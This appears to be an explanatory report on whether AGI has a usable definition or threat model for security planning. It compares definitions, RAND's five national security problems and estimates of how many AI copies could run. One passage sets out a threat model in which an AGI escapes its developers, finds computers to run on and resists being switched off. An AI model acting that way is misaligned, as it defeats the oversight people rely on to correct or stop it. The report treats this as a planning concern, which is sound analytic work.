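# Does anyone have a usable model of artificial general intelligence, and why does it matter for security planning?

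## What a threat model needs, and what planners fear from AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that would match or exceed people at most or all cognitive tasks. METR, a research group that measures what AI models can do, gives roughly this definition in its short briefing *AGI*. The briefing notes that others use different definitions and lists several companies that intend to build such a system. Security institutions have begun to take the prospect seriously. RAND, an American policy research organisation, started a programme on the geopolitics of AGI in December 2023, and in March 2025 one of its directors told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should plan for AGI's emergence.

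Planning against a danger normally starts from a model of it. But people who agree that AGI deserves a plan still disagree about what it would be and what it could do.

### The parts of a threat model

A threat model is a structured account of who could do harm, by what means, against what target, with what result and with how much warning. Defence analysts often shorten it to the formula "threat equals capability times intent". Greenhough's *The origin of threat assessment* traces the formula to a 1958 paper by J. David Singer, in which *perceived* threat equals *estimated* capability times *estimated* intent. Because the factors are multiplied, there is no threat if either is zero, which is why British nuclear missiles cause no alarm in Washington. A planner can be wrong about either factor, since both are estimates.

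Besides these two factors, a planner has to name the actor and the target, work out the consequence of an attack, and know how much warning to expect. For a familiar weapon, planners can say something about all six.

A country planning for an attack by the Minuteman III, the American intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), can look up the missile's specifications. *Minuteman III*, a reference page from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists a range of 13,000 km and a payload of up to three nuclear warheads, though since 2014 each missile has carried only one. Half of the warheads should land within about 120 metres of the aim point. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *LGM-30 Minuteman III* counts 397 missiles in place. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Boeing LGM-30G Minuteman III* gives a top speed of about 15,000 miles per hour. At that speed, 6,000 miles takes 24 minutes, but a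 real flight takes somewhat longer because the missile has to accelerate and climb first. Public sources differ on some of these figures (CSIS has an older estimate of 440 missiles), but the differences are small enough for planning.

American analysts do the same for missiles that could reach the United States. The Defense Intelligence Agency's one-page chart, *DIA Golden Dome Missile Threats* (2025), projects that China will go from 400 ICBMs to 700 by 2035, Russia from 350 to 400, and North Korea from ten or fewer to 50. Iran has none today but is projected to have 60 by 2035 if Tehran decides to build them. The missile model is therefore also weak on intent, but the analysts know exactly which decision they cannot predict.

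The U.S. intelligence community describes the threat from AI less precisely than the threat from missiles. ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) contains the opening remarks of Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, to a Senate committee. Gabbard expected the number of missiles threatening the American homeland to grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. She gave no comparable figure for AI. She said that AI capabilities were advancing rapidly, that China aimed to lead the field by 2030, and that hackers had used an AI tool for extortion in August 2025. She did not mention AGI.

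Here is what happens when one tries to fill in the same entries for both.

| Entry | Minuteman III | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The United States | A state, a company, a lone user, or the system itself |
| Intent | Analysts infer it from doctrine and politics | Depends on the actor; obscure if the system has aims of its own |
| Target (range) | Anything within 13,000 km | Anything that skilled mental work can affect |
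| Payload | One warhead of 300 or 335 kilotons | Blank |
| Accuracy | Half land within 120 metres | Blank; reliability varies from task to task |
| Number | 397 | As many copies as the hardware can run; no agreed figure |
| Speed | Roughly half an hour to target | Blank |
| Consequence | Known blast effects, probable retaliation | Depends on what the defender has |
| Warning | Years while a country builds the force, minutes after launch | Blank |

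Warning may be the hardest part of the threat model to fill in. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that nuclear technology needs distinctive facilities that outsiders can observe, whereas civilian and military AI are often the same thing. Their essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but a photograph of a data centre doesn't show whether its computers are being used to serve customers or to find vulnerabilities in a foreign power grid.

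A fair objection to this comparison is that a missile does one thing, while AGI by definition does many. Nobody keeps a threat model of electricity or of engineers. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, calls AGI "cognitive infrastructure", which suggests modelling particular uses rather than AGI as a whole. *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, summarises a meeting where experts leaned the same way, preferring to discuss systems that can automate much of research and development, work unsupervised for long stretches, or sway military outcomes. The objection is largely right, but it leaves most of the difficulty in place. Until someone works out which of these abilities AGI would bring, and how much of each, planners will have more items to model but the same missing information.

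### Four tests of a usable model

An account of AGI can be far less detailed than a missile data sheet and still be useful to a security planner, but it has to pass four tests.

Recognition is an outsider's ability to tell whether a given system qualifies without taking the developer's word for it. ICBMs are easy to recognize. The Defense Intelligence Agency defines one as a ground-based missile that flies a ballistic path of more than 5,500 km, and a radar track of one test flight can show whether a missile meets that definition. Players in a crisis exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential* found AGI harder to recognize. In the exercise, an American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it called AGI and asked for government support, and the players had to judge for themselves whether such claims were true.

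On ability, a threat model needs to specify what the system could do, at what scale, how fast and at what cost. "Expert-level hacking" is too vague because it leaves out scale, speed and cost. One expert-level hacker that costs a million dollars a day would matter little to planners, while a hundred thousand at a dollar an hour each would be a strategic problem.

A threat model should also estimate how attackers and defenders would fare once both had adjusted. Software that finds flaws in code helps attackers exploit them and defenders patch them, so a list of abilities is not enough to determine which side would benefit more.

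Finally, a threat model should cover warning, meaning the signs anyone would see beforehand. Warning of a missile attack can come over years, while a country builds its force, or in the minutes between launch and arrival. An account of AGI should likewise give some idea of whether the signs would build up in public over years or appear inside one company over weeks.

An account can do well on one test and fail the others completely. METR mentions a definition of AGI as a system that generates $100 billion in profits. An auditor could check that, but a defence ministry would learn nothing from it about what the system could do.

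### Where the term came from

The term "artificial general intelligence" seems to have first appeared in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on the danger of war that Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland presented at a conference on molecular nanotechnology in November 1997. The paper mainly discussed assemblers, hypothetical machines that would build things molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. It treated AGI as another source of the same danger. According to Red Hot Cyber's *The AGI Revolution*, AI researchers who were using the term themselves learned of the paper only around 2005.

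Gubrud's definition requires a system to rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, to acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and to be "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. Gubrud did not require the system to be conscious, as long as it could take over jobs such as managing a mine, flying an aircraft, analysing intelligence and planning a battle.

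The argument behind the definition starts from the Cold War, when people, more than materials, limited how fast countries could make weapons. People get tired, make mistakes, and sometimes refuse to fight a senseless war. Replacing them with machines would remove that limit. A fully automated industry can also build more of itself, so its output can double repeatedly, and a country that starts *n* doublings late has 1/2ⁿ of its rival's force. Gubrud thought that an assembler might copy itself in as little as fifteen minutes. At that rate, a country that started an hour late would be four doublings behind and outnumbered sixteen to one. Two evenly matched powers would therefore each have a strong reason to begin the build-up first, and perhaps to shoot first.

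Of the four tests, the paper does best on consequence, because Gubrud explained how the two sides would fare and why. But its alarming numbers are for assemblers, which remain hypothetical. Gubrud conceded that ordinary automated factories would copy themselves much more slowly, which makes the case for AI on its own a good deal less urgent. The paper does worse on recognition, because "essentially any phase" sets no threshold. Its reasoning about an arms race has aged well. Gubrud considered it implausible that any country would ever get far enough ahead to disarm the rest, but expected a race anyway because each would fear that another might.

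### The five problems that RAND named

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND published a list of five national security problems in February 2025, and Mitre presented it to the Senate the following month. His testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), loosely defines AGI as human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. The list has become a common starting point for planners, but each problem on it depends on a different guess about what AGI can do.

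The first fear is of wonder weapons, in which AGI suddenly gives its owner a decisive capability. Mitre's example is a cyberattack so thorough that the victim cannot retaliate in kind. His scenario of a million expert programmers available at the touch of a button is similar. This fear assumes that an extreme ability in one field arrives too abruptly for a rival to prepare and works the first time. It does not assume generality, because a machine that was good only at breaking into networks would be enough.

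James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts the nuclear version of this fear. Disarming a well-prepared nuclear power is a very complex operation that the attacker could never rehearse under real conditions, and the defender can respond with decoys, random movement and computers cut off from every network. This objection does not refute Mitre's narrower example, because a country might well lose its cyber forces and keep its submarines. But that country could still retaliate with something other than a cyberattack, so it is unclear how decisive the wonder weapon would be.

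Mitre's next worry is a systemic shift in national power, which rests on nearly the opposite assumption to the wonder-weapon scenario. AGI would have to be cheap and dependable enough for whole armies and economies to adopt it, but it wouldn't have to arrive suddenly or be superhuman at any one thing. Widespread adoption could then shift the balance in old military contests, such as hiding against finding or precision against mass. Mitre says that in the history of military innovation, adopting a technology well has counted for more than inventing it first. If that holds for AGI, a lead of a few months in the laboratory matters much less than the wonder-weapon scenario implies. The experts at the Federation of American Scientists meeting noted that China already puts more weight on spreading AI through existing industries, while American firms emphasise breakthroughs.

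The third problem is that non-experts could use AI as a "malicious mentor" to build weapons of mass destruction or virulent malware. This problem requires the least capable AI. The system has to know what a specialist knows and explain it patiently to someone who does not, and the wrong people have to be able to use it. The threat depends mostly on the claim that missing knowledge is what now holds such people back. Mitre grants that knowing how to build such a weapon is different from building it, but adds that AI agents may start to help with the practical steps as well. Fearon, who is sceptical about wonder weapons, regards this spread of destructive power as one of the main dangers.

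The entry for "actor" changes with what Mitre calls artificial entities. An AGI might escape its developers' control, operate across the internet by itself, and resist attempts to switch it off. To do this, it would need to pursue a goal over a long period without help, find computers to run on, and stay ahead of the people looking for it. It would also need a goal that conflicts with theirs, which is an assumption about motives that measuring its skill can't settle. Singer's formula fits badly here because planners used to inferring a government's intent from its history and interests have little to go on with a new kind of actor that has neither.

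The last problem is instability on the way to AGI, which governments' beliefs alone could cause. If one government thinks a rival is about to obtain a wonder weapon, it may act to prevent that, whether or not the weapon is possible. Karl Mueller makes this point at length in the same collection, and Gubrud made it in 1997. So even someone who thinks AGI is a fantasy has reason to worry about the race for it. The experts disagree about the remedy. Kreps thinks the danger lies in a long period when nobody can tell what the other side has, and so sees merit in a faster and more open race. Miles Brundage thinks speed is itself the problem, because competitors in a hurry cut corners on safety.

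These five fears do not all involve the same kind of machine. An AGI that patiently taught people but never acted on its own initiative would raise the third fear but not the fourth. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) reports a talk in which Mitre warned that the remedies can also conflict. For instance, restricting access to the most capable models would keep them away from amateurs, but it would also leave rival governments guessing about what those models can do.

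### Uneven abilities and deep uncertainty

AI systems improve more at some tasks than at others, a pattern usually called "uneven" or "jagged", so a planner cannot safely infer one ability from another or rate a system on a single scale. In RAND's *What to Expect from AI in 2026* (2026), William Marcellino, who directs the development of AI tools there, observed that a model able to win gold in a mathematics competition would also tell a user that joining a video call lets a person be in two places at once. People's abilities are more consistent, and someone who wins mathematics medals can be trusted to know that this is impossible.

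Marcellino concluded that people will be needed for a long time. The anecdote is weak evidence for that, since the next model may not make the same mistake. The pattern itself better supports another conclusion, that a system could become dangerous in one field years before it met anyone's definition of AGI. A government that waits for AGI to be declared may therefore be waiting for the wrong event. There may also be no clear moment at which to declare it. Gubrud already expected AI to develop through "varied and unexpected forms, bypassing human equivalence", which is hard to reconcile with a definition based on replacing human minds.

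Deep uncertainty means that the parties to a decision cannot agree on a model of how things work or on the probabilities of the outcomes. Two analysts may disagree about how many ICBMs China will have in 2035, but they share a picture of how countries build missiles and would accept the same photographs as evidence. With AGI, experts disagree about how it could be built. METR notes that some expect a few more years of larger models and more computing power to be enough, while others think that fundamentally new methods are necessary. The first group can therefore take a year of rapid progress as a sign that AGI is near, while the second sees only improvement in methods that will not produce it.

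Companies, not governments, are building these systems, as Mitre reminded the senators, so officials could learn a good deal by gaining access and experimenting. But access would not tell them where the threshold for AGI lies. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, call it "unknown, potentially unknowable", yet they want governments to prepare, because assuming that AGI won't arrive would leave the country "intellectually bankrupt" if it did. That reasoning alone would justify preparing for almost any imaginable catastrophe. The argument also depends on their other premise, that AI able to replace or outdo people is a technically credible possibility, and how credible it is depends partly on what one means by AGI.

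## Definitions of AGI and how far they agree

Most definitions of AGI compare a machine with people, but they differ in which people it must match, how many tasks it must match them at, and whether manual work counts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of how people predict AGI, lists eight definitions in common use. A system could meet some of them years before it met the others, so two people may agree on what it can do and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

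### Definitions by work, autonomy and effect

The best-known definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is hard to apply because "most" could refer to occupations, hours worked or wages, and each would give a different answer. The charter also doesn't exclude physical work, so a system that outperformed every lawyer and programmer might still not qualify because it could not nurse a patient or mend a roof.

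OpenAI needed a more exact definition for its contract with Microsoft, because the arrival of AGI would have ended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the wording changed. According to press reports in December 2024, the two companies had agreed that AGI would exist once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profit owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 they announced that a panel of independent experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They amended the contract again on 27 April 2026. eWeek's *Microsoft and OpenAI Rewrote Their Marriage Contract* reports that OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft through 2030 regardless of its technical progress, and Willison concluded that the AGI clause no longer had any effect.

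The companies may have had purely commercial reasons for this. Still, a great deal of money depended on a workable test, and they had good lawyers to write one, but they did without. The profit figure had little to do with general intelligence. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Definition of AGI* that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can also earn billions.

Surveys of AI researchers usually include questions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a term that has had more than one meaning. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in a survey published in 2016, defined it as machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. A more recent survey by Katja Grace and colleagues defines it as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The newer definition usefully includes cost, but the change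 from "most" to "every" makes it much harder to meet, because a single occupation that is hard to automate is enough to delay HLMI. Experts' answers shift a good deal with such changes in wording.

In 2024, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt introduced the term Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) for AI that matches or exceeds the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including adapting to new situations and learning new skills. A planner can infer more about ability from this definition than from most of the others, because a TED-AI can do whatever the best virologist or hacker can do at a keyboard. The definition leaves out speed and price, and it is hard to check because a tester would need top people from every field for comparison. METR uses a slightly easier standard in its own briefing, requiring AI to do almost all non-physical work as well as an expert, even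 complicated projects lasting months.

Some people reserve the term AGI for systems that set and pursue complex goals on their own, in many fields, without anyone specifying the methods. Such a system might become one of Mitre's artificial entities. But autonomy and skill don't always go together, since a brilliant system could wait for instructions and one that acts on its own initiative could be easy to stop.

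AI research automation is a narrower concept, in which AI systems do all or nearly all of the work of building better AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "Recursive AI" and require it to run the whole research process without human input. They treat it as separate from AGI and think it could come before or after. Planners care about it because it could reduce their warning time. Once AI improves itself, last month's assessment of its abilities may be badly out of date. Outsiders will struggle to recognise it because the work goes on inside companies. In February 2026 OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as its "first model that was instrumental in creating itself", which leaves open how much of the research the model did.

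Holden Karnofsky defined transformative AI in 2016 by its effects, as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters often take this to mean a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. METR also mentions a lower threshold, world economic growth of 10 percent a year. Anyone could check either threshold against published statistics, but only after it had been crossed, when it would be too late to prepare.

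### Capability, deployment and transformation

Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that forecasters often treat as one. A capability exists once some system has it, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when widely used products and workplaces rely on it. Transformation begins when the effects become measurable in productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states.

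Suppose a computer scientist predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both may be right, because the computer scientist is predicting the first working system and the economist is predicting a change in the labour market. A fifteen-year gap would be shorter than the delay with electricity, which took two to four decades to produce large productivity gains in American manufacturing. AI could spread faster than electricity did, because companies can deliver software over the internet almost at once (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months) and a capable enough system might help with its own adoption.

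The stage a planner should watch depends on the danger. The wonder weapon that Mitre described to the Senate requires only one working system, so a government waiting for signs in the economy would get no warning. A shift in national power requires wide deployment, which takes longer and produces more visible evidence.

Definitions don't explain all of the disagreement about dates. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

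### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) proposed a grid that rates systems on the way to AGI as well as those that reach it. They reviewed earlier definitions and drew six principles from them, including that a system's potential matters whether or not anyone has deployed it. In Sarma and colleagues' terms, the grid covers only the first stage.

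One side of the grid measures performance, meaning how well a system does compared with people:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 0, No AI | – |
| 1, Emerging | About as good as an unskilled person, or slightly better |
| 2, Competent | Reaches the 50th percentile among skilled adults |
| 3, Expert | Reaches the 90th percentile |
| 4, Virtuoso (later renamed Exceptional) | Reaches the 99th percentile |
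| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human |

The other side measures generality and has only two values. A narrow system does one task or a limited set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo are Virtuoso Narrow AI. In 2023 the team classified ChatGPT as Emerging AGI, the lowest level of AGI. "Competent AGI", which requires a system to match the median skilled adult at most of these tasks, comes closest to what people usually mean by AGI.

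Autonomy has its own scale, because users partly choose how much freedom a system has. At the lowest level, a person does everything without AI. At the higher levels, AI serves in turn as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert that leads the work with human guidance, and an agent that works alone. Greater ability makes the higher levels possible but not necessary, so a company could use a system with Expert-level ability purely as a consultant. Separating autonomy from ability helps planners because a rival could move a system from consultant to agent overnight without making it any more capable.

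The grid is hard to apply because "most tasks" means little without a list of tasks. Morris and colleagues discuss what future benchmarks would need but do not supply one. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) also object to treating generality as all or nothing, and propose a graded scale of five levels. The industry has not settled on one scale either. Fortune (2024) compared Google DeepMind's grid with OpenAI's five steps, which include AI that does the work of a whole organisation, a level the grid does not have.

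Percentiles are also limited because they rank people without measuring how much more the better ones can do. The median security professional may never find a serious flaw in a well-defended system, whereas someone at the 99th percentile may find several. Even so, the performance scale could be useful if planners applied it to one dangerous skill at a time. A defence ministry would learn more from a finding that a model is at the Expert level in breaking into networks and the Emerging level in laboratory planning than from the label "Emerging AGI".

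### Ten abilities from human intelligence tests

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of its mental abilities. The 33 authors include people with very different expectations of AI, such as Yoshua Bengio and the prominent sceptic Gary Marcus. To make the definition measurable, they used Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the framework behind most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed it by giving many people many different tests and looking for scores that rise and fall together, which suggests that the tests draw on a common ability.

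Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten abilities from this theory, each worth 10 percentage points. A system with full marks on all ten counts as an AGI. They tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 |
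| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems, planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning lastingly from new experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing them | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
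| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Much of the rise came from GPT-5's better mathematics and its ability to handle images and sound. Neither model could retain anything from one session to the next. The project's website lists no scores for later models. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, one of the project's co-authors, gave a 50 percent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030.

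This definition is better than the others for recognising AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples, so anyone with access to a model can grade it, although graders will sometimes differ. The definition is much worse for judging ability, because the tests cover what educated people can commonly do and deliberately leave out specialised know-how. A perfect score would not show whether a system could design a pathogen or shut down a power grid. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Pandemic AI" and "Cyberwarfare AI" separately and expect that either could arrive before AGI.

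Using human test theory for machines is open to several objections. Intelligence tests work on people because those who are good at one skill tend to be good at others, so testing a few skills is a fair guide to many more. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage, a combination that would be bizarre in a person. A test item may also measure something different in a machine. Khoja and Hiscott write that models do worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of reasoning with shapes, but that top models score 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people when the same puzzles are described in words. The low scores came mostly from failing to see the puzzles properly, though a psychologist would read them as poor reasoning.

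Many AI developers make up for missing memory by giving a model a very long text to work from, such as all the code in a project. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "contortion" that creates an illusion of generality, and argue that it is expensive and breaks down on tasks that take days or weeks. They may be right, but a network defender cares whether the intruder succeeds. If a model could run a month-long intrusion by keeping notes in a file, its score of zero for memory would be misleading.

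The theory also covers more than the ten abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the ten with a standard list of sixteen and finds that six physical or sensory abilities, including smell and touch, are missing. Leaving them out is reasonable for a definition of mental ability, but a full score would not imply manual skill, which matters for some weapons.

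The equal weights are a choice, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge, and so is adding the scores up. An AI could score 90 percent while being unable to store any new long-term memories, and they say it would then suffer from a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, goes further and replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

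M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores on the separate abilities, and p sets how far a strength can make up for a weakness. The formula gives the ordinary average at p = 1 and the geometric mean at p = 0. As p falls, the weakest abilities pull the result down more. GPT-5 scores 58 percent at p = 1, 16 percent at p = 0, and practically zero at p = −1. Fourati's 58 percent is a point higher than the published total. Averaging over the whole range from −1 to 1 gives 24 percent for GPT-5 and 7 percent for GPT-4.

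Fourati's basic point is sound, because a system that forgets everything can't make up for it by being better at algebra. His particular numbers are less reliable. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so he replaces zeros with one millionth. Had he chosen one thousandth, GPT-5's geometric mean would have been about twice as high. The same model can be scored as 58 percent, 24 percent or almost 0 percent of the way to AGI, depending on how its results are averaged.

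Google DeepMind's more recent proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), does not produce a total score. It lists its own ten faculties, including attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking). Testers would give the same unpublished tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then report how each system ranks against the people on each faculty. So far this is a plan with hypothetical examples, and Burnell and colleagues say that several faculties lack good tests. A profile would suit planners better than a single score, but a system could outperform 99 percent of these adults and still be far less capable than the best professional hackers. The profile would also leave out what a system tends to do by default.

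### Universal intelligence

It is possible to define general intelligence mathematically without comparing machines with people at all. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from an informal definition: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be any game, test or task that sends the agent observations and rewards in response to its actions. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins if it is right. The agent's score is

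Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent: a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes it.
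- Υ(π), the universal intelligence of the agent, is the weighted sum of all its rewards.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one thousandth, and one with a 20-bit description about one millionth. Legg and Hutter wanted to reward agents for preferring simple explanations, as people do. For example, people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, even though a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58 as the next term.

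Deep Blue scores very low on this measure. It gets a high reward in the environment "chess", but chess is complex enough to have a tiny weight, and Deep Blue fails in nearly every other environment. A simple program that remembers which actions have led to reward would score higher.

Nobody can calculate the score, because K, the length of the shortest program for an environment, cannot be computed. One can find a short program, but proving that it is the shortest would require ruling out every shorter one, and no general method can tell whether a program will eventually stop (the halting problem). *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) offers a substitute for testing real agents.

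Even an all-knowing examiner would have to choose a programming language, or more exactly a "reference machine", and the length of a program depends on that choice. Legg and Hutter consider this minor, because changing the machine alters K by at most a fixed number of bits. But an environment's weight depends exponentially on K, so a difference of 20 bits changes the weight about a millionfold. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) shows that a suitable choice of machine can make an agent's score depend almost entirely on any single environment. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes the related objection that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine nearly the whole score, though almost all environments are more complex.

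The formula is still useful as a statement of what "general" means, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adopts it as a formal idea of progress in AI. But security planners cannot use it to recognize AGI, because nobody can compute the score and Legg and Hutter set no value at which AGI begins. The score could also mislead planners about a machine's abilities, since a machine that excelled only at breaking into military networks would, like Deep Blue, score close to zero.

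### "High" and "low" AGI

Security planners might prefer to classify systems by owner and purpose. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, borrows the distinction in international relations between "high politics", which concerns survival and military power, and "low politics", which concerns trade and everyday cooperation. Low AGI is a commercial product whose developer answers to customers and regulators. High AGI belongs to a state, which builds it for military or intelligence purposes and keeps it secret. Max also expects state systems to be more predictable, closed and specialised in design than commercial ones.

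Unlike the definitions above, this one covers the actor and the intent in a threat model. It also explains how two governments could cooperate on technical standards for commercial AI while competing in secret over military AI. Its weak point is the boundary between low and high AGI. Max accepts that commercial advances flow into state programmes through hiring, copying and espionage, and a government could put a commercial model to military use. The same system might then change from low to high AGI with no change in its abilities, and an outsider who saw only the model could not tell which it was.

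### One model under five definitions

By February 2026, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the best AI systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions and could write code well and answer expert-level science questions. They still had trouble counting the objects in a picture, reasoning about physical space, and recovering from basic errors in longer pieces of work.

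Leading models have improved since then, so this section considers a hypothetical model from late 2026 that has all of these strengths and can also finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. The model still has some of the weaknesses and doesn't learn lastingly from experience, and people still direct the research it contributes to.

| Definition | Is it AGI? | Why |
|---|---|---|
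| Levels of AGI | Emerging AGI, yes; Competent AGI, disputed | It beats the median skilled adult at many tasks, but nobody has agreed which tasks make up "most" |
| OpenAI's charter | No if physical work counts; otherwise unclear | It would take data on how much paid work the model can really take over |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No | A zero for long-term memory storage limits it to 90 percent at most |
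| TED-AI | No | The best professionals can count objects and recover from basic errors |
| AI research automation | No | People still direct the research, though only the developer knows how much they contribute |

Only the lowest general level on Google DeepMind's grid has clearly been met, and ChatGPT had already reached it in 2023. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) found a similar split when he examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based on performance supported the claim. Definitions based on levels, human test theory or efficiency in learning new skills did not, the economic ones required evidence that AI was replacing workers, and a position that rejects the term AGI yielded no verdict. He chose and scored the definitions himself, using sources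 from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise illustrates the disagreement between definitions without measuring its extent.

Aguilera Briones also asks who gets to certify that AGI has been achieved. A developer that raises money on the promise of AGI has an interest in declaring it early, while one that would lose contractual rights has an interest in declaring it late. A government that adopts a company's definition also takes on the company's interest.

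Small changes to the model could reverse some of these verdicts. If its developer added a working long-term memory, the model might come close to a full score under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, while the TED-AI verdict might not change. Some other changes would matter greatly to a defender but leave every verdict in the table the same. For example, if the price of a day's software work fell by a factor of a hundred, an attacker with a fixed budget could run a hundred times as many copies.

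## Arguments from first principles about what AGI could do

In March 2025, Jim Mitre asked the senators how the U.S. government would respond if a leading AI company announced that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, all as good as the best 1 percent of the profession. Nobody had built such a model, but Mitre expected it to upset the balance between attackers and defenders in cyberspace. He did not explain how a model could do the work of so many people. The reasoning behind the number starts from familiar facts about software and computers, and others have used it to reach much larger numbers.

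### Copying, speed and shared learning

A company needs an enormous amount of computing power to train a leading AI model but far less to run one copy of it. The computers that trained the model can therefore run a great many copies afterwards. As a rough rule,

number of workers = computing power available / computing power each copy needs

Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, did this calculation for 2027. He estimated that the computers available for running models would by then produce about a trillion tokens an hour (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). He assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour. Dividing the first hourly figure by the second gave him roughly 200 million human equivalents, which he halved to leave some computers free for experiments. On the same assumptions, Mitre's million programmers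 would use less than 1 percent of the computers.

Aschenbrenner admits that his figure of 100 tokens a minute is a guess based on people's inner monologue. A model might need ten times as many tokens to do an hour of expert work, which would reduce his 100 million workers to 10 million. His argument about scale is still fairly robust, because even an error of a factor of a hundred would leave a million workers.

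A company can also run fewer copies at a higher speed. Aschenbrenner cites an estimate by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt that a company can trade k³ copies for a single copy that runs k² times as fast. With k = 5, it would give up 125 copies for one that is 25 times faster. It would lose four-fifths of the total output but get its answers sooner, which matters when each step of a job depends on the one before. Aschenbrenner thinks a company could use this trade to run a million AI researchers at about 100 times human speed.

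The last part of the argument is that copies can share what they learn. An employer has to train each recruit separately, but a company could teach one copy of a model and then duplicate it. So far this is less convincing than the argument about the number of copies. GPT-5 scored zero for lasting memory on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, and a model that retains nothing can pass on its experience only through written notes or retraining. Copies also share blind spots, so if one overlooks a flaw in some code, the others may well overlook it too.

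Forethought's *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* estimates that the amount of mental work AI models can do is growing more than twentyfold a year. Even with half as many doublings per year, it would grow about 4.5-fold a year and more than a millionfold in a decade.

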